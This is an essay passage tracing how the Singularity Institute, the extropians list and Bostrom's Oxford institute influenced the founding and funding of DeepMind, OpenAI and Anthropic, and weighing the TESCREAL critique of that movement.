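Wood gives no figures for how many readers the Shadow has driven away, but supporters of the Singularity Institute described some cases in a 2012 LessWrong discussion, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. A potential supporter sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether the institute was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, although the summary didn't mention accelerating change. A friend in Britain never used the word when discussing AI risk because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". One commenter knew a prestigious academic who dismissed the institute because of its name.

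Another commenter asked whether that academic would have been more impressed after reading further, since many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than the Singularity. The name clearly caused misunderstanding, but the doubt is reasonable because some people would have rejected the institute's ideas even if they had understood them.

The name put off some of the researchers the institute needed to persuade, but it also had advantages. One reader pointed out that it attracted intelligent people who were comfortable with strange ideas and liked thinking about the far future. Another noted that much of the institute's revenue came from its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

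The institute gave up the word "Singularity" soon afterwards, though officially for a different reason. The renamed institute, MIRI (2013), explained that Singularity University had bought the Summit in December 2012 and that, as part of the sale, the institute had agreed to change its name to stop people confusing the two organisations. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay from the same year, welcomed the change and concluded that it was "time to stop using the word".

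Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, who led the institute from 2011 to 2015, with improving its reputation among donors and its relations with AI researchers. Under him the institute also became more professional and, by its own description, moved its focus from "movement-building" to technical research, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from its new name.

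*The Singularity Wars* describes a similar history for the term "artificial intelligence", which became taboo in the software industry after the disappointments of the early 1990s. The essay's author had worked for a start-up that avoided the term even internally, although both founders had studied the subject. According to the essay, the institute chose "machine intelligence" partly to escape that stigma. The stigma disappeared anyway once AI products worked, which suggests that in the long run results affect a field's reputation more than its vocabulary does.

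### From the mailing list to the AI companies

The Singularity Institute and Kurzweil launched the Summit in 2006. *The Singularity Wars* calls it the institute's main public-relations tool, because well-known scientists and entrepreneurs gave the institute credibility by appearing on stage, even if they spoke about something else. Kurzweil's own link to the institute may have been less close than it looked. The institute listed him as a board member for several years, but a commenter who had read the minutes believed Kurzweil hadn't known this for most of that time.

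The Summit's most important effect was probably on DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis used the 2010 Summit to meet Peter Thiel, the institute's main backer, who then invested in their company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

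Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky. He was another early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

The link to OpenAI went partly through Bostrom. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford in 2005 and soon hired Sandberg, whom he knew from the extropians list. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller warning that creating superintelligent AI could be humanity's final act, for good or ill. Elon Musk praised it publicly, and Sam Altman called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Both helped found OpenAI in 2015. Musk also gave Bostrom's institute what Ough describes as the first major funding for work on AI safety.

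In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was in a position to know, but he was also teasing an opponent, since Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against the company are better evidence because Altman wrote them at the time. In May 2015 he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This shows that concern about very powerful AI was part of the motive, although Altman didn't say where he had got that concern.

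Some of the institute's staff directly influenced the technology. After working there, Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. He later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans and two research scholars created a test of whether models give true answers, which developers still use.

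Most of the technical breakthroughs came from outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton and his students in Toronto convinced the industry in 2012 that large neural networks worked, and researchers at Google invented the transformer in 2017. The transhumanists and the people they influenced had more effect on who tried to build AGI, who funded it and who worried about it than on the technology itself.

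Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 to teach entrepreneurs and executives about new technology. *The Singularity Wars* argues that its courses had little to do with the Singularity even as Kurzweil defined it, and reports that graduates shortened the university's name to "Singularity". A commenter objected that the university helped people contribute to accelerating change, which is what Kurzweil meant by "Singularity". On either view, the university spread the name widely but did little to study or build superintelligence.

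### The organisations that stayed transhumanist

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. *Next Steps*, a letter from its president, Natasha Vita-More, declared the institute's mission "essentially completed" and said the board would now promote Max More's Proactionary Principle. A former board member gave a less positive account on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, recalling that the institute had little financial support and was too far ahead of its time.

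When the Roots of Progress newsletter remarked that the extropians seemed to have disbanded "without directly accomplishing much", More replied in the comments that people from the community had created Bitcoin and "developed AI and neural nets". He wrote that they hadn't called their work extropian, "but that's where they came from". He added that two graduate students had started the institute with no money.

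More is right that the list's members had influence far beyond the institute, but he overstates how much. Szabo designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, and Hal Finney received the first payment in the currency, but nobody has established who created Bitcoin. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky took part in the list and later shaped the debate about AI, but most of the people who developed neural networks had no connection with the list.

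Humanity+ has survived, but its board lost several prominent members after the disputed election of 2009, and no leading AI company traces its origins to the organisation. Humanity+ also differed from the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute in leadership, donors and location, so the contrast with them does not by itself show that Singularity ideas were the more influential part of transhumanism.

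Comparing two periods at Bostrom's institute avoids some of these differences. The institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, a traditional transhumanist concern. Ough reports that the staff largely wound this work down in the early 2010s and turned to AI. The same director, at the same university, then attracted far more money and attention. Progress in AI was speeding up at the time, which must explain some of the difference. Still, this is fairly good evidence that outsiders were more interested in superintelligence than in the rest of the transhumanist programme.

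The culture of the early extropians list also damaged the institute's reputation, independently of any forecasts of a Singularity. In January 2023 Bostrom published an email about race and intelligence that he had sent to the list in 1996, apologised for it, and repudiated it as "disgusting". Oxford suspended him, then concluded that it did not consider him a racist, but a former colleague told Ough that the controversy had further damaged the institute's reputation. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024 after years of administrative conflict, and told Bostrom that the email was not the reason.

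### The TESCREAL charge

Some outsiders treat the movement's influence as an accusation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that a single family of ideologies drives the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for:

- transhumanism
- extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe
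- rationalism, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky's writings
- effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time people give
- longtermism, which makes the long-run future a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that the promise of a future utopia serves to excuse the harm that AI companies do to people now. They also object that engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test against.

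Ough's history supports part of this. Bostrom and Sandberg went from the extropians list to Oxford, and their institute helped start Overcoming Bias, from which the LessWrong forum grew. Toby Ord, who worked there, was a key figure in founding effective altruism, and longtermism draws on Bostrom's work. The groups overlap, but that does not show that their members share one ideology.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered an early version of the charge in their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that the TESCREAL label links movements with conflicting beliefs, as a conspiracy theory would, and leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Hughes had himself spent years accusing Singularitarians of helping the libertarian right, so he did not want to defend everyone the label covers. He objected to critics who left futurism to people like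 Thiel.

Wood's account of over-critics suggests a similar answer. A critic may find real faults in a movement's members, such as elitism or indifference to present suffering, but still has to show that the ideas themselves are false or harmful. More's comment about the extropians' achievements, though not a reply to Gebru and Torres, shows how he differs from Hughes. He accepts much of the family history and is proud of it.

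The charge of eugenics concerns enhancement more than the Singularity, since a person can expect superintelligent machines without having any opinion about human genes. In the IEET's 2013 survey, 61% of technoprogressives thought that parents should be able to choose their children's sex, intelligence and other characteristics. Transhumanists answer the charge by saying that eugenicists relied on state coercion, while transhumanists would leave the choice to parents. Critics can still ask whether many free choices would produce some of the same prejudice.

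The label is also a poor guide to what people want, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban superintelligence, and Kurzweil, who welcomes it. Gebru and Torres would reply that both men treat superintelligence as the most important event in history, and so help to draw attention and money towards it. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky suggests that a warning can have this effect even when it is meant to do the opposite, which is a reason to choose warnings carefully but doesn't make them false.

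### Discredit or influence?

Those who think Singularity advocacy discredited transhumanism can point to critics who used it against the movement. One was Reynolds, whose organisation opposed genetic enhancement. He took "cataclysmic" in the 2007 survey to mean harmful, and wrote that a large minority of transhumanists seemed happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results.

Yet dropping the Singularity would not have made the rest of transhumanism respectable. In 2004 Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas because he thought enhancement would undermine human equality, not because of the Singularity. When Wood planned a political project called RAFT 2035, he kept the word "transhumanist" in the background because it provoked hostile reactions. He did the same with "technoprogressive", though technoprogressives had been among the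 Singularity's sharpest critics.

A 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, provides evidence for both views. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that powerful AI might compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years and double the human lifespan. Extropians had hoped for much the same thing in the 1990s. But Amodei explained that he tried to avoid the science-fiction tone of talk about uploaded minds and space travel, because it makes people take such claims less seriously.

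Researchers could measure that loss of credibility by giving AI scientists, officials and donors the same argument about self-improving machines, calling the result a "Singularity" in half the copies and an "intelligence explosion" in the others, and comparing how many people in each group took it seriously. Adding a mention of transhumanism to some copies would show whether that word reduces credibility more. The Singularity Institute did some market research before it changed its name, but people's reactions to a name don't show how they would judge the argument.

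The best evidence of influence would be letters, diaries and investment records from before the AI companies succeeded. The movement changed little if the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI already planned to build AGI before they met transhumanists or read their work, and had other investors ready, but it changed a great deal if they altered their plans afterwards. Legg's early work for Goertzel suggests that at least one founder had contact with transhumanists long before he started a company.

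Talk of superintelligence has since spread to large companies and governments. Altman put the word "Singularity" in the title of a 2025 essay, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs the same year. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Energy Department to study the risk of losing control of advanced AI, including artificial superintelligence. A month later the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public supported it.

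If Singularity advocates had permanently discredited their subject, senators and large companies would not discuss it so openly. But this openness is only weak evidence of the advocates' influence, because AI is now so capable that people would probably be discussing superintelligence even if no transhumanist had written about it. There is stronger evidence from 2010 to 2015, when most AI researchers avoided the subject of human-level machines and investors had little commercial reason to fund them. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk still invested in companies that aimed to build such machines, and all three had encountered the idea through the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky or Bostrom.
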